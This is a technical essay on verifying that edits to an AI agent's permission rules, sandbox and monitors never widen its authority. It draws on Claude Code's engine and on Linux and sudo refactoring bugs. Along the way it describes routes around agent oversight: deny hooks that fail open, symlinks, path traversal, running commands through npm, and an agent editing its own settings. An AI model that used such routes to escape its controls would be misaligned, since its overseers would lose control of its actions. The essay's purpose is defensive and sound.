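# Verifying that changes to an agent's permissions, sandbox or monitoring never widen what it may do

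## Background: the code that decides what an agent may do

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an executable program with a defined set of arguments. A tool can, for example, write a file, search the web or run a shell command, which is a line of text specifying what program the operating system should start.

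Oversight code sits between the model and these effects, allowing some actions, blocking others and monitoring the rest. It consists of permission rules, a sandbox and monitors, together with the programs that enforce them. Developers edit it constantly to add features, remove annoyances for users, close security holes or tidy up. Any such edit can also widen what the agent may do, meaning that it lets the agent do something it could not do before. It is often hard to tell whether an edit does this by reading it.

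### One tool call, from proposal to effect

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Pirch and colleagues describe the loop that turns its text into action. The runtime, the ordinary program around the model, assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and passes it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call (the name of a tool and its arguments, in a fixed format), the runtime parses the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and passes the longer list back. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. Nothing happens outside the conversation until the runtime runs a tool, so that step is the natural place for oversight code.

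For example, suppose a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wants a cleaned-up copy of a table of sales figures. The agent works in `/work`. The model has written a short Python script and now proposes a shell command that runs the script and writes the output to `/work/sales.csv`. In this example, all three layers are on, and no setting lets the command skip any of them.

Claude Code first checks the call against its permission rules. Each rule pairs a pattern with one of three outcomes: allow the action, ask a person, or deny it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides the outcome, even if a later rule is more specific. A deny rule for `aws *` therefore blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command. Spaces in a pattern matter, so `ls *` covers the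 file-listing command `ls` with any arguments, while `ls*` also covers `lsof`, a different program. For the sales table, Claude Code compares the text of the command with the rules for shell commands and checks the target `/work/sales.csv` against the rules for files, as if the agent were writing the file directly. Instructions in the prompt may influence what the model attempts, but they don't affect these checks.

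The monitor reads the agent's actions and can stop them. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the monitor is a second language model, called the classifier, that reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, the classifier is meant to block any action that goes beyond the user's request, targets unfamiliar infrastructure or appears to result from hostile text the agent has read. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, so the classifier reviews the sales script even if the user has allowed every Python command.

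Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes the company's case for putting a model in this position. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. People guarding their own files might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was measuring its own product. The gap is still large, but the classifier also let through a large number of dangerous commands (116).

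If the rules and the monitor both allow the call, the runtime starts the script inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program and any programs it starts. Anthropic uses the Seatbelt framework for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write to the working directory and a temporary directory, and can read nearly everything on the computer. It has no direct network access. The sandbox can block actions that a permission rule cannot, because a rule checks only the text of the command, and `python3 clean.py` doesn't show which files the script will open. The operating system checks each attempt as it happens. The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file-editing tools run outside it, under permission rules.

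At the end of all this, `/work/sales.csv` exists.

### Policy, engine and configuration

What happened to that call depended on the policy, the enforcement engine and the configuration, and a developer can edit any of these without changing the others. The policy is the written rules about which requests to allow. A request is the software's record of one proposed action, including who wants to do what, to which resource, and in what context. The enforcement engine is the program that reads the policy and decides whether to allow each request. The configuration determines which policy files the engine loads, where it loads them from, and which layers are running.

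The same policy can produce different decisions under a different engine. Docker's *Permissions* documentation describes agent software that uses the same three kinds of rule but evaluates them in the order deny, allow, ask. When a tool call matches both an allow rule and an ask rule, Claude Code asks for approval, while Docker's software lets the call proceed.

Configuration can also widen what an agent may do, even when neither the rules nor the engine changes. In Claude Code, a path pattern with one leading slash is relative to a directory that depends on which settings file contains it. A rule against reading `/secrets/**` protects the project's own `secrets` folder if it is in the project's settings. The same rule in the user's personal settings protects a folder inside `~/.claude` instead, leaving the project's secrets unprotected. Access can also widen without anyone editing a file,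 because on a Linux machine without bubblewrap, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox unless an administrator has set it to refuse to start.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers judge such code against a standard from a study commissioned by the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumes that one of those people is malicious, has a legitimate account and can write programs. It proposes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

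Anderson set three requirements for any implementation. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. The system must always invoke it, and any programs that escape the check become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it always works correctly.

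The GCOS III operating system, which ran on a Honeywell computer, met none of these requirements. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement turned off. The supervisor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to check. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, Anderson cited the number of successful break-ins.

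Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The model corresponds to the untrusted user, the runtime to the kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to everything else), and tools to the kernel's services. They studied general-purpose assistants modelled on one named OpenClaw, and found that many open-source agents of this kind lack this separation. Model output, tool execution and file access all share one level of trust.

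Claude Code, which they did not test, has a separate sandbox layer, but Anderson's requirements are still hard for it to meet. The file rules don't cover a script that opens files by itself, and the sandbox doesn't cover the file-editing tools. The settings files are on the same disk the agent writes to, so the sandbox blocks writes to them. Anthropic warns that with file isolation switched off, a command could edit the settings and widen its own access on the next run. The engine also splits compound commands, strips a list of wrappers such as `timeout` and `nohup`, distinguishes read-only uses of the version-control program git from others, and asks a person about any command longer than 10,000 characters because its analysis stops at that length. Each of these provisions is sensible, but together they make a program that keeps changing and that nobody could check completely in an afternoon.

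### Two days in April 2026

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for Claude Code, gives an idea of how often this code changes. Version 2.1.111, released on 16 April, stopped asking users to approve read-only commands with wildcards, such as `ls *.ts`, and commands that begin by changing into the project directory.

Version 2.1.113 followed on 17 April and, by contrast, mostly narrowed what the agent could do. Deny rules began to match commands inside wrappers such as `sudo` and `env`, so a rule against the deletion command `rm` now also stopped `sudo rm`. Allow rules for the file-search program `find` no longer covered its `-exec` and `-delete` options, which run other programs and delete what it finds, respectively. Anthropic also fixed a bug that had let commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt. The same release replaced the JavaScript program with a native binary,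 compiled in advance for each type of machine.

None of these changes altered any user's policy. A rule against `rm` written in March was the same on 18 April, but it stopped more commands than before. The edits of 16 April let more commands run without a person's consent because those commands were judged harmless. That judgement seems right for `ls`, but it doesn't hold for every command that looks like `ls`. The current documentation still requires a prompt when `find`, `sort`, `sed` or git is used with a wildcard, because the shell replaces the wildcard with matching file names, and a file could be named `-delete`, which `find` would treat as an option.

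The native binary, by contrast, was a packaging change, and presumably nobody meant it to alter any decision about a request. Users had little more than that presumption to rely on. By November, Anthropic's documentation referred to version 2.1.302, about 190 version numbers later.

### Whom these systems trust

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They compared the proposals by how a user states a policy, how the system turns that policy into internal rules, and how it enforces them. Twelve enforce the rules deterministically, either with ordinary code or by asking the user; several others leave the decision to an AI model. Eleven base their policies on formal methods such as logic or typed languages. None comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct.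 Michael and Roesner think such a proof would be worth the effort, since this code is a small part of any agent and a guarantee about it would cover many untrusted components.

Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after first setting it, so researchers have mostly studied policies that don't change. The commercial agents do better but have odd gaps. For example, Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke a session's access to a folder.

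Six of the 21 proposals do not define whom they defend against. Most of the others defend against a well-meaning agent that errs, either through its own mistakes or because it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or document (prompt injection). Some also treat third-party tools as untrusted. All but one assume that the agent and its provider are benign. Anderson criticized the computer makers of 1972 for likewise expecting only mishaps, writing that "the controls that do exist are there to contain accidents or errors". Pirch and colleagues side with Anderson and treat the model as completely untrusted.

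This assumption determines how much a small gap in oversight code matters. If an edit opens a path by mistake, a well-meaning agent may work for years without coming across it, but an agent under an attacker's influence has a reason to look for it.

### A rule about /work

We can compare the methods for catching such gaps on a small example. An agent works on a software project in the directory `/work`. It may write to any path that begins with `/work/`, except those under `/work/.git/`. The exception protects the project's history and its hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically at certain moments. An agent that could write a hook could get its own code to run later, when somebody else uses git. Claude Code's sandbox also refuses writes to git's hooks and configuration.

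As code, the rule looks like this:

```
allow a write if  path starts with "/work/"
             and  path does not start with "/work/.git/"
```

Some months later a developer tidies the file. The name of the directory occurs twice, which is untidy and makes it easy to change one and forget the other. The developer stores the name once and builds both tests from it:

```
root = "/work"

allow a write if  path starts with root
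             and  path does not start with root + "/.git/"
```

A colleague reviews the edit and tries a few paths. Both versions allow a write to `/work/report.txt` and refuse writes to `/work/.git/config` and `/etc/passwd`, a system file outside the project. The colleague approves the change.

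## What it means for a change not to widen authority

The colleague should have rejected the edit. The tidied rule lets the agent write to `/workshop/a`, a file outside the project, because that path begins with `/work`. The old rule blocked the write because the path does not begin with `/work/`. The developer dropped the trailing slash, and the three paths the colleague tried give the same results with or without it.

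### Comparing two versions

Let P be the old version of the oversight code and P′ the new one, and let A(P) and A(P′) be the sets of all requests that each version allows. These two sets can be related in four ways.

| New version compared with old | Condition | Does the edit widen? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | A(P′) = A(P) | No |
| Narrower | A(P′) ⊂ A(P) | No |
| Wider | A(P′) ⊃ A(P) | Yes |
| Incomparable | Each allows a request that the other refuses | Yes |

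The new version is no wider than the old one when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the old version allows every request the new one allows. A single request that the new version allows and the old one refuses is enough to disprove this. Such a request is called a witness, and `/workshop/a` is a witness against the tidied rule.

The new rule allows everything the old one did, because any path that begins with `/work/` also begins with `/work`, and `root + "/.git/"` produces the same text as before. It is strictly wider because it also allows paths in which `/work` is followed by nothing or by a character other than a slash, such as `/work` itself, `/workshop/a` and `/work.bak/sales.csv`.

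Suppose the developer had also banned writes to `/work/secrets/` in the same edit. The two versions would be incomparable, and the edit would still widen authority even though it closed more paths than it opened, because an attacker needs only one.

Amazon's cloud company AWS has a tool that reports these four outcomes for policies in Cedar, its open-source language for authorization rules. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application whose single rule lets users view and comment on photos they own and on any PNG or JPEG that isn't private. A developer splits this into three rules for readability: one for owners, one for image files, and one forbidding access to private files. In Cedar, a forbid rule overrides every permit, so owners lose access to their own private photos. The tool reports the new version as less permissive, so the mistake opens no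 security hole, though users would have complained. When the developer instead makes privacy an exception to the image rule, the tool reports the new version as equivalent to the original.

The comparison must evaluate the old and new versions on the same set of possible requests. Cedar's reference documentation describes a function that checks whether one set of policies allows everything another allows, for every well-formed input in a given environment, and returns an input as a counterexample if it does not. If the new version recognizes a tool that the old one did not, the comparison should count the old version as refusing all requests to that tool, assuming it would have refused them. Otherwise, the comparison would omit the new requests.

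If each version is no wider than the one before it, the hundredth is no wider than the first, so a team can compare each version with only the previous one. Once the team accepts a widening, though, the wider version becomes the baseline for later comparisons.

### When the engine can ask a person

Policy engines for agents often give one of three answers, from least to most permissive: deny, ask a person, or allow. A new version is no wider than the old one if, for every request, its answer is no more permissive than the old answer. This means that every request the new version allows must have been allowed before, and every request it either allows or sends to a person must previously have been allowed or sent to a person.

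OpenAI's *Rules*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, orders the same scale from most to least restrictive: forbidden, prompt, allow. When several rules match a request, the most restrictive one wins. Adding a rule therefore can't loosen the decision on a request that some rule already matched, though it can for a request that no rule matched. Docker's software lacks this property because its evaluation order lets a new allow rule override an existing requirement for approval.

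Changing a permission from "ask" to "allow" widens an agent's authority, even though the agent can reach the same files as before. Lecture slides from UT Austin separate two questions about a permission system, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?", and this change affects only the second. After the change, an agent that follows an attacker's planted instructions no longer needs a person's consent to do damage. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands found that people are a weak check, but they did refuse some of the commands.

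Changing "ask" to "allow" also counts as a widening because the effect of "ask" depends on how the user runs the agent. Anthropic documents a Claude Code mode that denies the call instead of prompting, so for users of that mode, the change permits a call that was previously refused. In another mode that skips prompts, the same edit may change nothing. Someone comparing two policies usually can't tell which mode every user has chosen, so they have to assume the worse case. A change from "deny" to "ask" is also a widening, because the user may say yes.

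### Permission and authority

A(P) is a set of requests, but we care about the effects the agent can cause. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), call the first permission and the second authority, adapting a distinction that Bishop and Snyder drew in 1979. A program's permissions are the actions it may perform on things it can reach directly, while its authority is every effect it can cause, including through other programs.

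In one example, Alice has permission to read the file `/etc/passwd` and Bob does not. Alice is also allowed to talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission to. Nobody has broken a rule, and a list of Bob's permissions would not show this authority, which depends on Alice's behavior as well as on who has which permissions.

Miller and Shapiro also compare two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file its user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access. In practice both programs run with all of the user's authority, although only `cp` needs it. An engine that approves `cp` because the two names look harmless has started a program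 that could, if tampered with, open everything the user can.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use "authority" more narrowly, to mean the ability to access a resource, but they raise a problem that also applies to A(P). Security textbooks often describe access as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. The table shows access at only one moment, and Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that a description of a security mechanism is incomplete without the rules for how access may change over time.

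Suppose a developer moves our rule about `/work` out of the program and into a file, `/work/policy.txt`, which the engine rereads before each decision. At first, the two versions allow the same requests. But the agent is allowed to write to `/work/policy.txt`, so it can now rewrite the rule, whereas under the old version it would only have created a useless text file.

Calculating authority exactly would require predicting the behavior of every program involved, which is generally impossible. Miller and Shapiro therefore use conservative bounds, which either reliably rule out a given authority or leave it possible. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority for a small programming language, separating what a program can do now from what it may eventually be able to do.

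### Where permissions and authority come apart

Suppose the policy lets the agent write under `/work/` and run `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. Here npm has Alice's role. It runs whatever test command is in the project's `package.json` file, which is in `/work/`. The agent can therefore put any command in that file and run it, limited only by the sandbox, if there is one.

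The size of a change in A(P) is therefore a poor guide to the change in authority. Adding `npm test` to a policy adds only one request but may give the agent control of the whole machine. Removing permission to run Python directly may have no effect, since the agent can still start Python through npm. Anthropic warns of a similar problem with tools that run other commands, because an allow rule for `devbox run *` covers any command after `run`, including the deletion command `rm`. The exception for `/work/.git/` in our example guards against the same kind of problem.

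Symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to a file or directory elsewhere, cause a different problem. If `/work/out` is a link to `/home/ann/.ssh`, then a write to `/work/out/authorized_keys` passes our rule and can change who may log in to Ann's account. Comparing the old rule with the new one won't reveal this, because both are applied to the path as written. Claude Code's file permissions check both the path the agent asked for and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location, in case somebody has changed the link since the check.

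Two permissions can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. An agent can't leak customer records if it can read them but send nothing out, or if it can post to a public website but has never seen them. An agent with both permissions can publish the records. Miller, Yee and Shapiro discuss a 1984 argument by Boebert with the same structure, in which Bob, who may read secret data, gets from Alice the right to write to an area that people with lower clearance can read, then copies the secrets there.

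Set inclusion rules out new combinations of requests if the engine judges each request without regard to earlier ones. When A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the old version already allowed any series of requests that the new one allows. Engines that count or remember requests need a comparison of whole sequences. Dangerous combinations can still arise from widenings that reviewers accept. One reviewer may approve access to the records in March and another may approve the website in May, because each addition looks reasonable on its own.

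An edit can make a monitor raise fewer alerts while it blocks exactly the same requests. A(P) stays the same, but the agent's authority may change. If an alert used to bring a person who stopped the agent after its first bad email, and now nobody comes, the agent can send a thousand. The cautious solution is to add a fourth answer, "allow and alert", between "ask" and "allow", so that dropping an alert counts as a widening. This will sometimes be too strict. Dropping alerts that nobody read does no harm, and if most of the dropped alerts were false alarms, people may pay more attention to the rest. But both cases depend on how people respond to alerts, so somebody would have to check them separately.

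The hardest case to spot is a new deny rule that fails. Claude Code lets users add their own checks as hooks, which are scripts that run at set moments, such as before each tool call. According to Anthropic, a script blocks the call if it ends with exit code 2. The call normally continues to the ordinary permission rules if the script ends with code 1 (the usual Unix code for failure), is missing, or takes too long. Since version 2.1.295, users have been able to make these failures block the call by setting `onFailure` to `block`.

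Adding a hook that only ever denies can't widen an existing policy, because if the hook fails, the earlier rules still apply. But replacing an ordinary deny rule with such a hook can widen the policy, because requests get through when the script fails, unless another rule blocks them. An attacker who can influence the command will try to make the script fail. If an engine returns "allow" whenever any rule crashes, even adding a deny rule can widen the policy, since a crash may let through a request that an older rule would have refused.

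A(P) therefore has to include requests that get through because something broke. Course notes from Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization* give the traditional remedy, which is to deny by default and grant access explicitly.

### The argument behind every check

All the methods for checking edits to oversight code support some part of one argument:

1. Every request that the new version allows, the old version also allowed.
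2. A request describes everything that matters about its effect.
3. Every action the agent takes passes through the engine.
4. The version that runs is the version somebody checked.

Therefore, the agent's authority has not grown.

Any effect the agent can cause after the edit results from a series of actions, each of which the engine allowed as a request. Because this engine is the one somebody checked, the old version would have allowed the same requests. The requests fully determine the effect, so the agent could have caused it before the edit. If decisions depend on history, the description of a request has to include that history.

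Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The claim that the new version allows nothing new is about two pieces of text or code, so it can be proved mathematically. Tests can refute it by finding a request that the new version allows and the old one doesn't, but they can prove it only if they cover every request or every relevant class of requests.

Whether a request describes its effect depends on the tools involved and their surroundings. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential that merely permits sending mail, so the mail service would check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. They also point out that a tool may begin forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same, so that the same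 request has a new effect.

Zhou and Zhang write the requirement as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls let through. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. They think a program could check this requirement under three conditions: the policy and the tool descriptions are written in a simple enough logic, the translation never leaves out a resource that a call might touch, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. The evidence for the second condition is therefore an accurate description of what each tool does, which somebody must update when the tool changes.

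Anderson requires that the system always invoke the reference monitor, which here means that every action must pass through the engine. Whether it does depends on how engineers have built the system. The evidence is a list of all the routes from the agent to the outside world, along with a sandbox or network barrier that closes any that bypass the engine. AWS, for instance, sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls against Cedar policies. It says that enforcement applies to all tool traffic routed through the gateway, so a customer still has to make sure that no traffic takes another route.

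This premise is stronger than the argument needs, because it would be enough to show that the edit opened no new way around the engine. If an agent could bypass the old engine by running a Python script, and can bypass the new one only in the same way, its authority hasn't grown. In practice, it may be easier to show that no bypass exists than to show that a system with bypasses has exactly the same ones as before.

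Build and release records are the main evidence that the checked version is the one running. They show which source code went into the program, which settings files it loaded, and who could have changed them. How a safeguard behaves can also depend on the user's machine. On Windows, a failing hook can block a tool call if Git Bash, a Unix-style shell, isn't installed. Anthropic notes that a failing PowerShell hook without an explicit `onFailure` setting stops blocking calls once the user installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash.

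Even systems with machine-checked proofs rely on unproved assumptions about much of this. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language for agents and proves properties of its enforcement core in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The paper says these proofs assume that tools have only the effects they declare, all relevant writes and messages pass through a point that the model includes, nobody tampers with the monitor, and the Python code that translates policies for the core is correct.

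The argument works in only one direction. If a check finds a witness, permissions have grown, but authority may not have. For example, an agent that can already run any program outside a sandbox may have been able to write to `/workshop/a` before the edit to our rule. The edit would still be a mistake, and it would begin to matter once somebody turned the sandbox on.

### Why "no wider" does not mean "safe"

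Showing that a change does not widen authority only establishes how the agent's new version compares with its old one. If the old version allowed too much, an equivalent new version does too. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists one command that checks whether an updated policy grants new access compared with the existing one. Separate commands check whether a policy rules out access that the user specifies and whether it could make a resource public.

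Comparison with an earlier version is popular because the old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write down what the agent should never do. An absolute check needs that list, and it catches only what somebody thought to include. But the comparison doesn't distinguish a good widening from a bad one. A developer who adds a feature usually means to allow something new, and the witnesses help a person judge whether the edit allows only that. The comparison also doesn't measure usefulness, so a policy that refuses every request would pass against any earlier version.

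Suppose our developer notices the missing slash and puts it back. Any correct comparison will show that the rule is now equivalent to the original. But if the engine compares paths exactly as the agent writes them, both the original and the corrected rule allow a write to `/work/../etc/passwd`. The two dots mean "the directory above", so the operating system writes to `/etc/passwd`, which the colleague's test seemed to show was protected. Both rules also allow a write to `/work/./.git/config`, despite the exception for git. A single dot means "this directory", so that path refers to `/work/.git/config`.

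## Security bugs that entered through refactoring

The missing slash in the `/work` rule is an invented example, but developers of widely used security code have made very similar mistakes. Refactoring means restructuring a program without intending to change what it does. In each case below, a developer reorganized, sped up or extended protective code, and the new version allowed something the old one had blocked. Nobody edited a policy in any of these cases. Five come from Linux and programs that run on it, and the sixth comes from an AI agent. Each has a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws.

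### waitid() (CVE-2017-5123)

On Linux, a program that has started another program can call `waitid()` to learn how it ended. The kernel writes the answer to an address that the caller supplies, so it must first check that the address lies in user memory, the part that ordinary programs may use. Without that check, any program could make the kernel overwrite kernel data.

The old code repeated these checks for each field of the answer, which took time. Linus Torvalds, Linux's lead developer, had added faster functions, with names beginning `unsafe_`, that skip the checks so that a developer can do them once and then write many values. In May 2017 kernel developer Al Viro switched `waitid()` to these functions in the commit *waitid(): switch copyout of siginfo to unsafe_put_user()* (Viro, 2017). He wrote in his summary of the whole series of commits that it aimed to simplify the code and reduce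 overhead.

Kernel code must make two calls before using the fast functions, as Corbet (2017) explains in *unsafe_put_user() turns out to be unsafe*. `access_ok()` checks that the address is in user memory, and `user_access_begin()` lifts a hardware protection that otherwise keeps the kernel from touching user memory. Viro's new code called `user_access_begin()` but not `access_ok()`. On a processor with that protection, a developer who forgets `user_access_begin()` soon finds out, because legitimate writes fail. Forgetting `access_ok()` doesn't affect callers that pass user-memory addresses, so normal use doesn't reveal the mistake.

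Cook (2017), in *CVE-2017-5123 Linux kernel v4.13 waitid() not calling access_ok()*, warned that the missing call could let local attackers write directly to kernel memory. Chris Salls discovered the fault, which lasted less than five months. Cook's fix added six lines on 10 October.

Many people had looked at the code in the meantime, and many tests had run on it. An automated test crashed while starting a kernel that contained this patch, and Viro's reply traced the crash to a different error, inside the fast function. Torvalds looked at the patch because of that crash, according to Corbet, but still nobody noticed the missing check. In July, a bug report by Markus Trippelsdorf (2017) showed another patch in the series failing a `waitid()` test from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

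Those tests checked whether `waitid()` worked, so they did not pass it an address in kernel memory. A test that did so on both versions would have found the difference, because the old version returns an error and the new one writes to the address. Corbet suggested detecting missing checks with static analysis, which examines code without running it, or with extra code in debugging kernels that raises an alarm. A reader of the article proposed giving checked addresses their own type, so that a tool could flag any unchecked address that reached the fast functions.

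In *Merge branch 'waitid-fix'*, Torvalds (2017) said he had hoped that the word "unsafe" in the function names would prevent "these kinds of stupid bugs". The eventual remedy, *make 'user_access_begin()' do 'access_ok()'* (Torvalds, 2019), moved the address check inside the call that the hardware already forces developers to make, so the check no longer relied on developers' attention.

### Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847)

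A pipe carries data from one program to another. The kernel keeps the data in pages, which are blocks of memory, usually 4 kilobytes each, and appends new data to the last page if it has room. When a program puts part of a file into a pipe without copying it, the pipe's record points to a page of the kernel's own in-memory copy of the file. The kernel must not append to that page, because doing so would change what every other program sees when it reads the file.

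Until 2020, the kernel distinguished the two kinds of page by which table of functions a record pointed to. Hellwig (2020) replaced the tables with a flag on each record that means "data may be appended here". In *pipe*, the message accompanying the change, Hellwig observed that the tables were all identical and that inverting the earlier test "allows for much nicer code".

The new version was safe only if the "data may be appended here" flag was off in every record for a file's page. Two functions from 2016 created such records without setting the flags, so the field kept whatever the memory had held before. This was harmless for years because none of the existing flags did anything dangerous. After the clean-up, a record could still have the append flag set from an earlier use of the same memory, and a program with permission only to read a file could then alter it.

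Max Kellermann, who discovered the problem, writes in *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* that the clean-up commit "did not introduce the bug, it was there before", and only made it easy to exploit. He is right that the mistake was older, but the commit still widened what programs could do, because afterwards the kernel let them make changes that it had previously prevented. A team that checks each edit only for new mistakes would have approved this one.

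The commit was made in May 2020, and the repaired kernels came out about 21 months later, in February 2022. The first sign of the fault came in April 2021, when a customer of the web host where Kellermann worked complained of a log file that would not decompress. After more complaints, a scan of the disk turned up 37 damaged files from three months. Kellermann came to suspect the kernel and wrote two short programs that reproduced the damage. Kellermann then searched the 185,011 commits between a version without the fault and a version with it. Repeatedly testing a version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one identified the responsible commit in 17 steps.

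A suitable test would have checked that a program with read-only access to a file could not change it, using pipes that already had a long history of other uses. The same test could easily have passed on a fresh pipe. Tools that detect reads of uninitialized memory might also have found the fault. An attempt to prove the two versions equivalent would have found it too, because the proof requires that every record for a file's page has its flag off, and it would have failed at the two functions from 2016. Someone reviewing only the lines changed in 2020 had little reason to open those functions.

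### regreSSHion (CVE-2024-6387)

OpenSSH is the program that most administrators use to log in to Linux machines over a network. In October 2020, its developers revised how it writes log messages and accidentally removed a protection dating from 2006.

The OpenSSH server gives each client a limited time to log in, two minutes by default. When the time runs out, a timer interrupts the server, possibly while it is rearranging its own memory. The code that handles the interruption may therefore call only functions that are safe to use at that point, and on many systems the function that writes log messages is not safe. After a researcher reported this problem in 2006, the developers added a guard that made the server exit immediately on those systems instead of writing a message, but a 2020 revision removed it.

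As a result, Debian's *CVE-2024-6387* lists the bug as introduced in version 8.5p1 and fixed in 9.8p1. *regreSSHion* (2024), the advisory from Qualys, the security company that found it, adds that versions before 4.4p1 had the original bug and that versions from 4.4p1 until 8.5p1 were safe. On Linux systems with glibc, an attacker could run code as root, the account with full control of the system, without logging in. The bug went unnoticed for more than three and a half years in a program that Qualys considers among the most secure in the world.

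In *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem*, Damien Miller (2025) publicly answered some critics who had argued that the mistake was unreasonably careless or even deliberate. The OpenSSH developers write each change for the OpenBSD operating system and then merge it into a portable version for other systems, which contains extra lines of its own. Miller was doing such a merge by hand and lost two of the extra lines in a diff (a listing of changed lines) of about 500 lines. Other developers review nearly all substantial changes before they go in, but "the merge process is not reviewed again". Miller also points out that the bug would have been a poor choice for a deliberate back door, because an attack takes many hours, is easy to notice and often fails.

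That unreliability also makes the bug hard to test for. A test that let the timer run out would almost always have passed, since Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to interrupt the server at a damaging moment. DShield's *SSH "regreSSHion" Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH* comments that old vulnerabilities come back when developers add no test for the fix. This is true in general, but static analysis would have caught this bug more reliably than such a test, by listing every function that the timer code can reach and rejecting any that is unsafe during an interruption. A much cruder check might also have been enough. The portable version's extra lines are known in advance, so a script could report any that a merge removes, and a reviewer could then ask for the reason.

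### User namespaces (CVE-2018-18955)

A Linux user namespace gives a group of programs its own set of user IDs. A program can be user 0, the administrator, inside the namespace and an ordinary user outside it. Sandboxes and containers depend on this feature. The kernel must translate correctly between the two sets of IDs whenever it determines who owns a file.

The translation table consists of ranges, such as "users 0 to 999 inside are users 100000 to 100999 outside". A change in Linux 4.15 raised the limit from five ranges to 340. To search long tables quickly, the new code made two sorted copies, one for each direction of translation.

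Namespaces can also be nested, and the kernel must then convert the outer numbers in each range to the numbers it uses for the whole machine. The new code copied the table before this conversion and converted only one of the copies. According to Horn's message describing the repair, *userns* (2018), this made some ownership checks go wrong, so a program could appear to have rights it lacked over a file. According to Horn's public notice, *Linux kernel* (2018), a user with administrative rights inside such a namespace could bypass access controls on things outside it. The repair moved the copying and sorting to after the conversion. The fault was present for about ten months, from the release of version 4.15 in January 2018 until the repaired versions came out in November.

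Comparing the old and new kernels on inputs the old kernel accepted would have shown no difference, because tables with five ranges or fewer still worked. The old kernel refused tables with six ranges, so a comparison on one of those would have reported a widening. The developer would have replied, correctly, that the change was meant to accept longer tables, and this intended widening would have hidden the unintended one.

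A better test would have compared the fast search with a slow, simple one that checks the converted ranges one at a time. The two should always agree, including when namespaces are nested. Translating a number outward and back, then checking that it was unchanged, would also have helped. Either test needs six or more ranges to find anything, so whoever writes it has to know that the code takes a different path above five.

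### sudo (CVE-2025-32463)

The sudo program is an enforcement engine that lets a user run certain commands as root, according to a policy in a file named `sudoers`. It can also run a command with a different root directory, which makes a chosen folder the top of the file system for that command. This is called a chroot, after the system call that does it.

Sudo 1.9.14, released in June 2023, was meant to match commands against the rules more accurately when a chroot was involved, according to release notes quoted in *Vulnerability advisory* (Mirch, 2025). Earlier versions only put the name of the chosen root directory in front of the path they were examining. From 1.9.14 on, sudo switched to the new root directory before comparing the command with the rules.

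Sudo used to stay in the real file system until it had decided whether to allow a command. After the change, it consulted system libraries while working inside a folder the user had chosen, and those libraries looked there for their settings. Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, warned in *CVE-2025-32463* (2025) that an attacker could use this to run any command as root without being listed in `sudoers`.

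Mirch reported the bug to Miller in April 2025, and the repaired version came out on 30 June, two years after the faulty one. Miller restored the old method and announced that the option for choosing a root directory would be removed because it was error-prone and few people seemed to use it. By October, CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility* (2025) had relayed reports that attackers were exploiting the bug.

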